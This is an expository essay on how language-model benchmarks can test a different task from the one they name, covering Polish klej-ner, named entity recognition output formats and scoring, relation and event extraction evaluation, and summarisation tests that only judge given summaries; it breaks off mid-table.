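# Ill-defined tasks in language-model benchmarks: when the task tested is not the task named

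## What a task definition fixes, and what counts as a mismatch

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test items and a way of scoring the answers. Designers usually group the items by task, and many of the task names are older than the models. Examples are named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places, organisations and the like in a text), summarisation and question answering. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, gave these names fairly specific meanings through years of competitions and shared datasets. A score under such a name is informative as long as the items test the task named, but sometimes they test something else.

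The Open PL LLM Leaderboard, which ranks language models on Polish, contains a clear case of mismatch. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) lists named entity recognition among the abilities the leaderboard evaluates, and the test it uses for this is klej-ner. Each item is one sentence, and the model picks one of six labels for the whole sentence: person, place, organisation, time, geographical name, or no entity. The score is accuracy, the share of sentences labelled correctly.

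The model never has to find a name. *Evaluation of Few-Shot Learning for Classification Tasks in the Polish Language* (2024) prints a prompt for the same dataset, and one of its worked examples is a sentence about a special session of the City Council. The answer given is "organisation". It does not include the words "City Council", so the scoring cannot check whether the model identified them.

The items come from KLEJ, an earlier Polish benchmark. Rybak, Mroczkowski and colleagues (2020), in *KLEJ*, started from 85,000 sentences in which human annotators had marked the named entities. They threw out every sentence with entities of more than one type, thinned out the person class, merged dates with times and added some sentences without any entity. That left about 20,000 sentences with one label each. They were open about the result: they called it named entity classification and wrote that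 it "differs from traditional NER task" (NER being the usual abbreviation), while arguing that it was about as hard and tested similar aspects of language understanding. *HerBERT* (2021) kept nearly the same name, "name entity classification". On the leaderboard it became named entity recognition, and *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) still used that wording in April 2026. So the dataset stayed put and the name moved. (The leaderboard's entry for klej-ner does mention classifying sentences into six categories, so a reader who gets that far can work out what happened. A reader of the list of abilities cannot.)

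### The parts of a task form

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, defines a language task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, with natural language on at least one side. People can specify the mapping in words, which Schlangen calls an intensional description, or with a dataset of example pairs, which is an extensional one. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of speech recognition, where the description in words is that the output transcribes the audio in the input. Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, describe a benchmark as a task with a specific format, a dataset of correct pairs and a metric.

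Together, these give a task form with four parts: the input the model receives, the outputs it may return, the rule that determines whether an output is correct, and the metric that combines the results into a score. The standard definition of a task is the form that a research field normally means by the task's name. The standard definitions of the three tasks above are roughly as follows.

| Task | Input | Permitted outputs | Correctness rule | Usual metric |
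|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | A text and a list of entity types | Any number of spans (stretches of text with an exact start and end), each with a type | Span and type both match an entity in the gold answer, the one the dataset treats as correct | Entity-level F1 |
| Summarisation | A text | A new, shorter text | Keeps the main content; in practice, resembles a reference summary | Similarity to the reference, e.g. ROUGE or BERTScore |
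| Question answering | A question, sometimes with a passage | An answer, in words or figures | Agrees with the gold answer | Exact match or accuracy |

The task definition in the first row has changed the least. Many researchers use CoNLL-2003 as their reference point. It was a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. *SpeedRead* (2013) explains that, under the CoNLL-2003 definition, a system has to detect the borders of each entity and then assign it one of four types. *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) uses thirteen types, all from one specialist domain, but still requires the start, end, text and label of every mention.

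Entity-level F1, which *Annotated Job Ads with Named Entity Recognition* (2023) calls standard practice, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) defines precision as the percentage of the entities a system returns that are correct, and recall as the percentage of the entities in the text that it finds. *SpeedRead* gives the example "Columbia is an American university located in New York," which contains an organisation (Columbia), a miscellaneous entity (American) and a location (New York). Suppose a system gets the first two right but marks only "York" as the location. The partial match counts as an error, so two of the system's three entities are correct and it has found two of the three in the text. P, R and F1 are therefore all 0.67. The klej-ner filter would have removed this sentence because it contains three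 entity types.

The metrics in the other two rows vary more. *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)* (2025) scores summaries of earnings calls and financial news with BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and scores question answering by accuracy. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) describes a finance suite that requires an exact match for answers, and the Polish leaderboard counts character edits between the model's answer and the gold one. These differences change the definition little, because the variants share the same permitted outputs. The model writes a summary or comes up with an answer. A prompt in *FinBen* (2024), for example, instructs the model to perform abstractive summarisation on a text, which means summarising it in new words.

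### How far a benchmark can depart

A task mismatch occurs when a benchmark reports a score under a task's name but tests a different form of the task. Benchmarks differ from the standard form to varying degrees, and the smallest differences hardly count as mismatches.

Rewording the instruction does not change any of the four parts of the task definition. Scores can still fluctuate when the wording changes, as Zhou and Shbita (2026) point out in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*. This makes the measurement unreliable, but it still measures the same task.

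A change of output format goes a step further. Systems for named entity recognition traditionally returned one tag per word: B for the beginning of an entity, I for its continuation, and O for everything outside. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that language models handled these tags poorly in preliminary trials, and that examples in this format took up much of the prompt. Models were therefore asked for a list of names with their types, such as "New York (location)", and scored by F1 over that list. The list keeps almost all the information but loses each name's position, which seldom matters except in a text where "Washington" is once a person and once a city. A reasonable test is whether a few lines of code could turn one output into the other without any further understanding of the text, and tags and lists come very close to passing it.

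Designers can also loosen the correctness rule without changing the system's output. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (2024) scores the same tools under two rules. One requires the right boundaries and the right database identifier for every mention. The other pools the identifiers a tool predicts for a document and compares them with the correct set, so a tool can miss a mention, or misjudge where it ends, without penalty if it predicts the identifier elsewhere in the document. Scores were generally higher under the pooled rule, and the researchers warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The pooled rule suits document indexing, but it measures something coarser than recognising mentions, and a report that gives the pooled figure should say so.

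In some benchmarks, part of the task is already done for the model. The Polish leaderboard uses questions from a television quiz. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists a closed-book version, which gives only the question, and an open-book version, which adds a passage to read. Whoever supplies the passage has already done the searching, but the model still has to produce an answer, so a good part of the task remains. The two versions have separate columns, so readers can tell them apart. It would be misleading, though, to quote the open-book score as the score for answering questions unaided.

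In the most extreme mismatches, such as klej-ner, the permitted outputs no longer contain what the task is named for. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) includes a prompt under the heading "QA" that supplies a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is valid, YES or NO. The leaderboard's question-answering test, dyk, has the same format. The leaderboard lists another test, psc, as "Summarization of news articles", but Rybak and colleagues built its items from pairs of existing summaries, and the model only decides whether both refer to the same article. They called this task text similarity.

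The conversion test also shows that klej-ner's two forms can be converted in only one direction. A system that finds all the spans in a sentence can read the label off them, but knowing the label does not tell a system where the spans are. Rybak and colleagues argued that the two forms are similar enough in what they test. *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) went back to the same corpus, restored the span labelling, and trained and tested the same models on both forms. One model, HerBERT-large, scored 96.07 in accuracy on the sentence labels and 87.79 in entity-level F1 on the spans. The metrics differ, so the gap between these scores is meaningless, but the order of the models can be compared. Among the four large models that read up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), Polish RoBERTa-v2 came second on the labels and last on the spans. Among the four smaller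 ones, the order barely changed. On this one corpus, then, the two abilities overlap a good deal, but a reader still could not safely use one ranking in place of the other.

### Two senses of "ill-defined"

The term "ill-defined" covers two real problems that are easy to confuse. Zhou and Shbita apply it to tasks whose goals or criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or subjective, so that no fixed standard determines whether an attempt succeeded. One of their examples is turning a plain-language description into a sequence diagram, which shows the messages that pass between the parts of a system. One description can have many valid diagrams.

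*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a related problem, in which an item has more than one correct response. Its example is the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may read it as an old wartime slur. The paper defines a model's true performance as the probability that its response is correct under at least one reasonable reading, so both yes and no count as correct here. Evaluations usually choose one gold answer and measure the probability that the response matches it. On items like this one, they mark acceptable responses as wrong and understate the model's true performance.

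A klej-ner item has none of these difficulties, since it has one right label that a computer can check. The defect is that the items don't match the benchmark's name. They test a well-defined task in another form, which is the sense of "ill-defined" that "task mismatch" refers to. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar case in a footnote, where the guidelines tell raters to call a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every item then has a definite answer, but the test may still be a poor measure of derogatory language if the list is bad.

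The two defects can occur together, and fixing one may cause the other. A text has many good summaries, so the summaries a model writes are hard to score. Asking the model whether a given summary fits the text gives each item a single right answer, but it changes the task from writing summaries to judging them.

### Construct validity, and where a mismatch comes from

A mismatch reduces a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A construct is an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at recognising entities, and the test score stands in for it. Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that each pair of input and output is correct, from validating it, which means arguing that the pairs exemplify the task well. Schlangen's example is a set of accurate descriptions of pictures that all show giraffes.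 The set passes verification, but it exemplifies giraffe description rather than image description. Similarly, the labels in klej-ner could all be correct, and checking them again would not reveal the mismatch.

Subramonian and colleagues, borrowing from measurement theory in the social sciences, separate two sources of dispute about whether a benchmark is valid. People may disagree about conceptualisation, which covers what abilities the task involves and what counts as doing it correctly. Or they may agree on that and disagree about operationalisation, the choice of format, dataset and metric to measure it. Better data or a better metric can settle a dispute about operationalisation, but will do little when people have different tasks in mind.

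A mismatch can come from how a task is conceptualised or how it is operationalised. KLEJ looks like a case of operationalisation. Rybak and colleagues clearly had the traditional task in mind, since they compared theirs with it, but they converted the data so that all nine KLEJ tasks would fit one scoring scheme of classification or regression. A conceptual mismatch is harder for a benchmark's creators to notice. A team that takes question answering to mean choosing the right option will build a multiple-choice test and call it question answering, and a reader who expects the model to come up with answers will misinterpret the score. Such differences are fairly common. When Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners how clearly and consistently the field defines eight familiar tasks, no task got the highest rating from everyone.

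The standard definition of a task comes from shared tasks, widely used datasets and textbooks rather than from any single authority. Later researchers adopt it, sometimes explicitly, as *SpeedRead* did with CoNLL-2003. The definition can settle some parts of a task and leave others open. In named entity recognition, the system locates stretches of text and gives each a type, but researchers disagree about which things to mark. *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) states that there is no strict definition of a named entity, and *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) notes that diseases count as entities in work on adverse drug events but may not in work on drug interactions. A benchmark with an unusual list of types still tests named entity recognition in the standard sense, because the form of the task is the same.

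The form of a task can also change. Subramonian and colleagues say that SQuAD, a question-answering dataset from 2016, arguably shifted what practitioners meant by question answering from open-ended retrieval of information to reading comprehension, where the question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Supplying the passage removes part of the task under the older meaning but is ordinary under the newer one, which is why the table above allows a question "sometimes with a passage".

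One objection to this idea of a mismatch is that if usage sets the standard, a substituted form will become the standard once enough people copy it, and the mismatch will disappear without anyone having fixed anything. Something like this may have happened with question answering, but it has not happened with named entity recognition. In September 2026, Perełkiewicz and colleagues still described labelling spans as the original setup and KLEJ's version as a recasting of it.

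## Named entity recognition and other extraction tasks: finding items in a text or labelling what is given

In standard named entity recognition, a system finds the names in a text and gives each a type, and a script compares the result with the gold answer. The shared task described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* used English and German texts. The scoring script for the CoNLL competitions, conlleval, adds up exact matches and errors over the whole test set and computes F1 from the totals. *Old Content and Modern Tools* (2016) later applied it to historical Finnish newspapers.

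The sentence "Maria Costa left Siemens for Acme Bank in Lisbon" has four gold entities: Maria Costa (person), Siemens (organisation), Acme Bank (organisation) and Lisbon (location). If a model returns Maria Costa (person), Siemens (organisation) and Acme (organisation), the third is wrong because it leaves out "Bank". Two of the model's three entities are correct, so precision is 2/3. It has found two of the four gold entities, so recall is 1/2. Entity-level F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

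Under this rule, the shortened name counts as both a wrong entity and a missed one, so the model scores lower than if it had left the bank out. Leaving it out would have raised precision to 1 and F1 to 0.67.

Other tests ask for less than this, or score the same answer more loosely. The table shows what happens to the Costa sentence.

| What the test asks for or scores | Gold answer | Model's result | Score |
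|---|---|---|---|
| Spans with types, exact match | Four entities | Two right, one cut short, one missing | F1 0.57 |
| Names with types, no positions | Four names | Two right, one cut short, one missing | F1 0.57 |
| A label for each token | Ten labels | Eight right | Accuracy 0.80 |
| The entity types present | Person, organisation, location | Person, organisation | F1 0.80 |
| "Does it mention an organisation?" | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |

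The last row is document classification, where neither of the model's mistakes affects the score. A model could get this item right from the word "Bank" alone. Listing the types present is a little more demanding, because missing Lisbon still lowers the score. Shortening the bank's name doesn't, and neither would missing Siemens, since one organisation is enough to put "organisation" on the list.

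In another substitute task, the model receives a span, such as "Acme Bank", and only has to label its type. The Costa output isn't enough to calculate a score on this task, but both of its mistakes would be impossible here because they were mistakes in finding names.

How much of the task remains when the spans are supplied depends on the data. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) report that Gemma-4-31B-it scored 94.6 on CoNLL-2003 when only the position of a span counted, and 84.7 when its type counted too. These are character-level F1 scores, a lenient measure that would give the Costa answer 0.80. With their method, models also labelled 31.7% of the correctly marked organisations as locations. Labelling a supplied span can therefore still be hard, but it doesn't test whether the model would have found the span.

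### Counting tokens instead of entities

Token scoring keeps the model's task the same but changes what counts as correct. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the Costa sentence has ten tokens, and the model is wrong only about "Bank" and "Lisbon", so its accuracy is 0.80. But a model that found no names would still score 0.40, because four of the tokens lie outside any name, and it would score far higher on ordinary prose, where most words do.

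F1 over the tokens inside names avoids that problem. The model marked four of the six tokens and made no false marks, so its token-level F1 is 0.80, well above the 0.57 for whole entities. Token-level F1 can also be the lower of the two. If a text has three one-word names and one five-word name, and a model finds only the short ones, its entity-level F1 is 0.86 but its token-level F1 is 0.55, because the missed name counts as five tokens. Converting one score into the other requires the model's actual answers.

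Token-level scores are still sometimes described as standard. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares models on 500 Marathi sentences using what it calls "standard NER metrics computed at the token level". It defines precision as the share of tokens labelled as entities that are entities. Its fine-tuned models also predict labels that don't mark where an entity begins, so two neighbouring names of the same type can't be separated. The paper states that its scores are token-level, but calling them "standard" may lead readers to compare them with entity-level results.

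In *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), some language models returned multi-word names as single items. The researchers split these names into tokens by hand and labelled each token, so that all systems could be scored the same way. Those models had done the standard task, which includes finding where each name starts and ends, but the scoring ignored those boundaries.

Entity-level scores can also be loose. *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (2025) reports both a strict score and a relaxed one, which accepts any partial overlap regardless of type. Under the relaxed rule, "Acme" would count and the Costa answer would get 0.86. *DeformAr* (2025) points out that scoring scripts also differ in how they handle malformed tag sequences, such as a continuation tag with no beginning tag before it, and that these differences can change scores significantly.

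### Why generative models have trouble pointing

Older systems for this task mostly used encoders such as BERT, which label each token in a text, so the position of each label is known. A generative model writes new text, which is not tied to particular positions in the input.

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the workarounds into three families. In tagging, the model copies the text and puts markers around the names. In matching, it writes out the names, and a program searches for them in the text. In indexing, it gives the character positions where each name starts and ends.

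Tagging and matching rely on exact copying, and models tend to tidy up text as they copy it. One French place name appeared in the test data as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama-3.3-70B found it but returned "Saint-Gaudens", a string that doesn't occur in the input, so the search failed. Indexing relies on counting, which went much worse. The same model's character-based score on named entity recognition varied with how it had to report the names: 27.7 with plain character positions, 70.0 when the researchers wrote the positions into the input, and 82.8 with tagging.

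Asking for one tag per word causes its own problems. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation*, IBM's 2024 benchmark, suggests that the tags may have been missing from its models' pre-training data. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a report on a language model for finance, had already argued that encoders suit named entity recognition better, and that a generative model can't determine what to tag unless the prompt includes extensive annotation guidelines. Its evaluation kept only persons, organisations and locations, and needed more worked examples in the prompt than other tasks did.

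IBM's team settled on a format from BloombergGPT, a list of names with their types, and called the metric for it Entity F1. Unlike entity-level F1, with which it is easily confused, this metric ignores the positions of the names in the text.

Leaving out which occurrence of a name is meant probably matters little for short inputs. When Semin and colleagues also asked for the occurrence number ("the second Siemens"), scores rose by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial search task full of repeated phrases, but there was no clear benefit on named entity recognition, where most names in an input are unique. The loss from omitting the number should grow with document length.

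A list can also preserve more information than IBM's does. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) uses a prompt that requires the model to list entities in order of appearance and repeat any that recur. A program can then match each entity to its place in the text, as long as the model hasn't skipped one.

The shorter list of entity types may be a bigger departure in IBM's benchmark. Some of its tests drop the rarer types to save space in the prompt. The model still has to find names and label them by type, but it has fewer types to confuse, so its score can't be compared with one on the full dataset.

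With inline markers, the model doesn't have to report positions. *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had a model rewrite "Columbus is a city" as "@@Columbus## is a city" when asked for locations. A program can remove the markers, check that the original sentence is left, and find the name's exact position. XML tags, as in `<person>Maria Costa</person>`, work the same way and also give the type. With either format, the model still has to find every name, set both boundaries and choose a type, and the usual script can score the result.

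When a model copies the text incorrectly, an evaluator must still either discard any invented names or count them as errors, as Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenNER 1.0*. They tested two language models of about 32 billion parameters on datasets in 52 languages, with inline markers and five examples in the prompt. Both scored about 60.6 in entity-level F1, while the two best fine-tuned multilingual encoders scored 84 to 85. The language models dated from 2024 and didn't officially support many of the languages.

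### What the output format does to the score

Two years later the gap had largely closed on general English text, at least for models trained on the task. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, once for each of five output formats. Two datasets are flat, meaning names don't overlap, and two are nested, meaning some names contain others. In one biomedical sentence, for example, the protein "PU.1" is part of the DNA entity "myeloid PU.1 binding site". The average F1 scores were as follows.

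| Output format | Keeps positions | Flat datasets | Nested datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with inline brackets | Yes | 91.91 | 82.85 |
| Text with inline XML tags | Yes | 91.71 | 82.67 |
| Names grouped by type | No | 90.78 | 81.69 |
| Names with occurrence number | Yes | 91.17 | 80.07 |
| Names with character positions | Yes | 53.91 | 34.53 |

LLaMA3.1-8B with inline brackets scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 93.64 for the best encoder system in the comparison. But on the biomedical dataset GENIA, the best language model was four points behind.

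The last row of the table shows a mismatch in the other direction. Character positions follow the standard definition most literally, since a span is a stretch of text with an exact start and end. But a benchmark that required these models to write the positions would mostly test whether they can count characters, and models that recognise entities very well would score poorly. The grouped list has the opposite defect, since it gives no positions. It scores only about a point lower than brackets, though the comparison is slightly unequal because there are no positions to check.

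No output format works best in every case. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (*Lost in Formatting*, EACL 2026) ran more than 280 fine-tuning experiments with six formats, eight models and six datasets, counting only exact matches of span and label. On OntoNotes, where the average input has 24 tokens and two or three entities, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 87.6 and 90.1 in all six formats. On BC5CDR, a biomedical dataset with 188 tokens and 19 entities per input, the same model scored 45.0 when it wrote a list of name-and-label pairs and 89.7 when it copied the text with a tag after every word.

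Their explanation is that a model asked for a list can skip names in a long text or get stuck repeating one, while a model asked to tag the text has to make a decision at every word. On a drug-safety dataset with about one short span per input, listing did slightly better than tagging.

The word-by-word formats here use the same B, I and O tags that gave IBM trouble, and fine-tuned models handled them well. The tags were therefore a poor fit for models that were only prompted, not for language models in general.

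Ravikumar and colleagues say their six formats carry the same information, so anyone with the input could convert one into another. This is true of their example, "Alice visited Paris," but less clear for BC5CDR, where the same entity often recurs and the lists don't give positions. Part of the gap on that dataset might therefore come from matching names back to the text, though the omissions and loops they observed surely account for more of it.

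With inline markers, one copying error can also ruin an entire answer. Štulc and Drchal gave no credit to outputs whose text differed from the input, and 34.6% of answers across their six datasets failed for this reason. To prevent these errors, at each generation step they blocked every token that neither continued the input nor formed part of a valid tag. Only 56 of 255,312 answers then failed, and the score of the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, rose from 11.3 to 56.4 on CoNLL-2003.

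Yet the same small model reached 71.5 when it listed each name with a few words of context and a program then searched the text for them. The constraint guarantees where a span is, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Applying the constraint also requires access to the model's decoding, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't give.

### When the model doesn't know what the labels mean

A benchmark can keep the standard form and still measure something unexpected if the model has to guess what the labels mean. *Semantic Span Annotation* (Goyal, Krishnan et al., ACL 2026 student workshop) asked eight models to copy documents and put XML tags around the relevant spans. On FiNER-139, which has 139 accounting labels for figures in company filings, Claude Opus 4.6 had an exact-match F1 of 8.8% when given only the label names and 57.5% when also given a short definition of each label.

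The permitted outputs, the scoring rule and the metric were the same both times. Much of the model's difficulty was in choosing the right label, but a reader who saw only the 8.8% might conclude that it couldn't find financial figures in a sentence.

The exact size of the jump is uncertain, because each test used 100 documents and FiNER-139 averages 0.3 spans per document, so the score probably rests on about 30 gold spans. But all eight models gained at least 24 points, so the direction is hard to doubt. On a synthetic set of financial documents containing personal data, however, where the labels were familiar things like names and addresses, definitions lowered the scores of all eight models. Opus's score fell from 36.2% to 30.8%.

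One scoring step can lower the score of a correct answer, and it deserves more attention than it gets in the study. After each run, the program merged predicted spans with the same label if fewer than ten characters separated them. In the Costa sentence, only " for " separates Siemens from Acme Bank. A perfect answer would therefore become three spans, including "Siemens for Acme Bank", and its F1 would fall from 1.0 to 0.57. It is unknown how often this happened in the real data, but it could affect documents that list several names in a row.

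The collection also includes GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments in which each emotion label applies to the whole comment. The researchers treated the full comment as the span and acknowledge that this is a boundary case. It is the reverse of klej-ner, because here a classification dataset is included in a benchmark for finding spans.

Goyal and colleagues found that models mostly failed by leaving spans out, and that allowing slightly wrong boundaries raised F1 by less than three points on average. Supplying the spans in such a test would remove the main source of error. But Zhan and colleagues found that their models tended to give entities the wrong type, so supplying the spans there would leave much of the difficulty in place.

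### Relation extraction when the entities are supplied

Relation extraction builds on entity recognition. It aims to find facts that link two entities, for instance that Maria Costa works for Acme Bank. *What do You Mean by Relation Extraction?* (2022), a survey of datasets, describes the typical version as extracting triples of an entity, a relation and another entity from text. It uses a different name, relation classification, for deciding which relation holds between a given pair of entities.

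Suppose the gold answer for the Costa sentence contains three relations: Maria Costa used to work for Siemens, Maria Costa now works for Acme Bank, and Acme Bank is in Lisbon. The model from the worked example got only Maria Costa and Siemens exactly right, so under exact scoring it can get at most one of the three relations, however well it handles the word "left".

If a benchmark gives the model the pair "Maria Costa" and "Acme Bank" and a fixed list of relations, the model only has to choose one label for the pair, which is classification. It no longer has to find either name, notice that the bank's name has two words, or pick this pair out of the twelve ordered pairs that four entities form.

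A system that labels given pairs of entities may still have to do some of the selecting if the test includes every pair and a "no relation" label. This simpler task is still open to scoring mistakes. *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT Relation Extraction System* (Olek, 2023) examines RECENT, which labels pairs of entities that annotators have already marked. Its reported F1 on the TACRED dataset was 75.2, just above the previous best of 74.8, but Olek corrected errors in the evaluation and got 65.16.

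In end-to-end relation extraction, as described in *Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (2021), a predicted relation has to match a gold one in both entities, their types and the relation itself. The survey reports F1 scores still below 60% on this version. Human annotators' agreement with each other, measured the same way, was only about 51.9%.

Even among systems that do find their own entities, researchers have used different rules for judging the entities. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, distinguish three. All of them require the right relation, and they differ in what they demand of its two arguments, the entities it links. Strict requires the right boundaries and the right type. Boundaries ignores the type. Relaxed accepts an entity of several words if at least one of its words has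 the right type. For the relation between Maria Costa and Acme Bank, the rules treat the second argument like this:

| Model's second argument | Strict | Boundaries | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme Bank", organisation | Right | Right | Right |
| "Acme Bank", location | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Acme", organisation | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Taillé and colleagues argue that the Relaxed rule can't evaluate end-to-end extraction at all, because it reduces entity recognition to classifying entities.

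The most common mistake Taillé and colleagues found was comparing a new system's Boundaries score with older systems' Strict scores. Three papers from 2017 and 2019 did this on the ACE datasets, which consist largely of news. To measure the effect, Taillé and colleagues trained their own models and scored each under both rules. On ACE05, one BERT-based model scored 59.6 under Strict and 62.9 under Boundaries. Across their models, they estimated that the mistake inflates scores by 2.5 to 3 F1 points, or around 5%.

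That is enough to change which system ranks first. In their collection of published ACE05 results, the highest Boundaries score is 63.4 and the highest Strict score is 62.8. The easier Boundaries rule raises scores by much more than this 0.6-point difference, so the system with the top Strict score was probably the better one.

On another dataset, CoNLL04, the same switch made almost no difference, with scores of 67.8 under Strict and 68.0 under Boundaries. Taillé and colleagues attribute this to CoNLL04 having only four entity types, with each relation linking one fixed pair of them, so a model that gets the relation right has almost always got the types right too. In ACE05, the PART-WHOLE relation alone can link nine different pairs of types. The 5% figure therefore applies to ACE05, and using it to correct scores on other datasets would introduce a new error.

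One group of researchers introduced the Relaxed rule on CoNLL04 and at the same time dropped an entity type, changed the split between training and test data, and averaged F1 differently. Later papers confused this setup with the earlier one.

The worst case combined a looser rule with easier data. Sanh and colleagues described a Strict evaluation in 2019, but their code checked only the last word of each argument and ignored its type. They had also removed every sentence without a relation from the training and test sets. Taillé and colleagues could establish this only by reading the code. The only clue in the 2019 paper was a relation score for a model that had never been trained to find entities, which would be impossible under a standard evaluation.

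### Event extraction and the cost of supplying triggers

Work on event extraction has measured what happens when a test supplies part of the answer. An event has a trigger, which is the word that signals it, and arguments, which are the people and things involved. In an example from *The Devil is in the Details* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), "quitting" is the trigger for the end of a job, and Elon Musk, the person concerned, is an argument. Systems usually detect the triggers first and then look for the arguments of each.

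Peng and colleagues surveyed 116 papers from four conferences between 2015 and 2022, and reproduced eight systems. They identified three pitfalls: differences in preparing the data, differences in what systems may output, and the habit of giving systems the correct triggers.

Scores depended heavily on how the data was prepared. Most of the papers used the same dataset, ACE 2005, but three common scripts convert it into noticeably different test data. The smallest version has 6,040 arguments in 22 roles, and the largest has 9,683 in 35, partly because it keeps expressions of time and value. The system PAIE scored 15.2 points lower in argument F1 on the largest version than on the smallest. Yet 63% of the papers either didn't specify their preparation or used their own script, which nobody else had adopted.

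The second pitfall is close to the distinction between finding and labelling. Some systems label a ready-made list of candidate phrases, while others mark any stretch of text or generate the answer freely. Peng and colleagues show that if the gold argument is "Chief Executive" and the system picks out "as Chief Executive of", this counts as one correct answer and two errors for a system that labels candidates, but as a single error for the others. A system with a candidate list also can't return a phrase that isn't on it. When the researchers converted all outputs to the same candidate lists, argument F1 changed by between −2.6 and +2.3 points on one version of the data.

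The choice of triggers had the largest effect. Of the papers that covered only argument finding, 95.45% tested their systems only with the correct triggers supplied. Peng and colleagues ran seven systems with both correct triggers and predicted ones, which contain mistakes.

| System | Argument F1, correct triggers | Argument F1, predicted triggers | F1 of the predicted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
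| PAIE | 73.2 | 56.7 | 75.0 |
| CLEVE | 69.6 | 54.7 | 75.0 |
| DMBERT | 67.2 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| BERT+CRF | 64.3 | 47.1 | 69.2 |
| EEQA | 63.9 | 45.0 | 69.1 |
| DMCNN | 51.6 | 35.2 | 62.8 |
| BiLSTM+CRF | 45.3 | 34.9 | 72.4 |

Every system lost between 10 and 20 points. The order stayed the same, so a researcher who only wanted to know which system was better would have got the right answer from either column. The distances changed, however. DMBERT's lead over BERT+CRF shrank from 2.9 points to 0.1, and DMCNN's lead over BiLSTM+CRF from 6.3 to 0.3. Part of this reflects the quality of the triggers, since BiLSTM+CRF detects them much better than DMCNN does. (PAIE has no trigger detector and borrowed CLEVE's output.)

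Comparing a score obtained with correct event triggers supplied to one obtained with predicted triggers is misleading, and the way scores are published makes this mistake easy. PAIE appears far ahead of CLEVE in their original papers, which reported 72.7 for PAIE with correct triggers and 61.1 for CLEVE with predicted ones. When Peng and colleagues tested both with predicted triggers and the same scoring on the fullest version of ACE 2005, PAIE got 52.7 and CLEVE got 61.0.

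## Summarisation: writing a summary or judging one

Several benchmarks report tests as summarisation even though the tests supply the summary and the model writes nothing. These tests are further from the task they name than event-extraction tests that supply the triggers, which still require some extracting.

Anyone who writes a summary has to select what matters, condense it, stay faithful to the text and write readably, and can do some of these well and others badly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had eight models summarise 150 documents from six domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. Human annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors and identified which of the document's key facts the summary contained. In English, the six large language models in the study scored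 83.5 to 89.4 out of 100 for faithfulness, but 37.1 to 54.8 for completeness. These 2024 models did worst at selecting content, and also differed most on it.

When a model judges summaries, somebody else has already decided what to include and how to put it. A model that only checks whether a summary fits a text has to notice unfaithful statements, but a summary that misses the main point still passes if the text supports everything in it. Picking the better of two summaries involves more, because the better one may be more complete or more readable. Even then, the model only has to recognise the better summary, and one glaring error in the other can be enough to decide. Ranking a longer list is much the same comparison repeated.

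### Building true and false pairs

Summary-pair verification, the task of deciding whether a summary fits a text, requires both matching and mismatched pairs. Human-written summaries in existing datasets aren't always faithful to their texts, so treating them all as matches introduces errors. For *USB*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023) took the opening section of Wikipedia articles as a summary of the rest, and asked annotators to remove whatever the rest didn't support. The annotators deleted about 22% of the words. Without these edits, many mismatched pairs would have been labelled as matching.

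To make a false pair, a designer can attach the summary of a different text, change a fact in a good summary, or collect the mistakes that models make when they summarise. The choice largely sets the difficulty. Take this short text:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool for 14 months. The roof is unsafe, and repairs will cost 3 million pounds. Swimmers will get free buses to a pool in Denby.

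The last column of the table counts how many of each summary's words also occur in the text.

| Summary | Faithful? | Words found in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick will close the swimming pool for 14 months because the roof is unsafe. | Yes | 13 of 14 |
| Harwick must shut its baths for over a year to mend a dangerous roof. | Yes | 6 of 14 |
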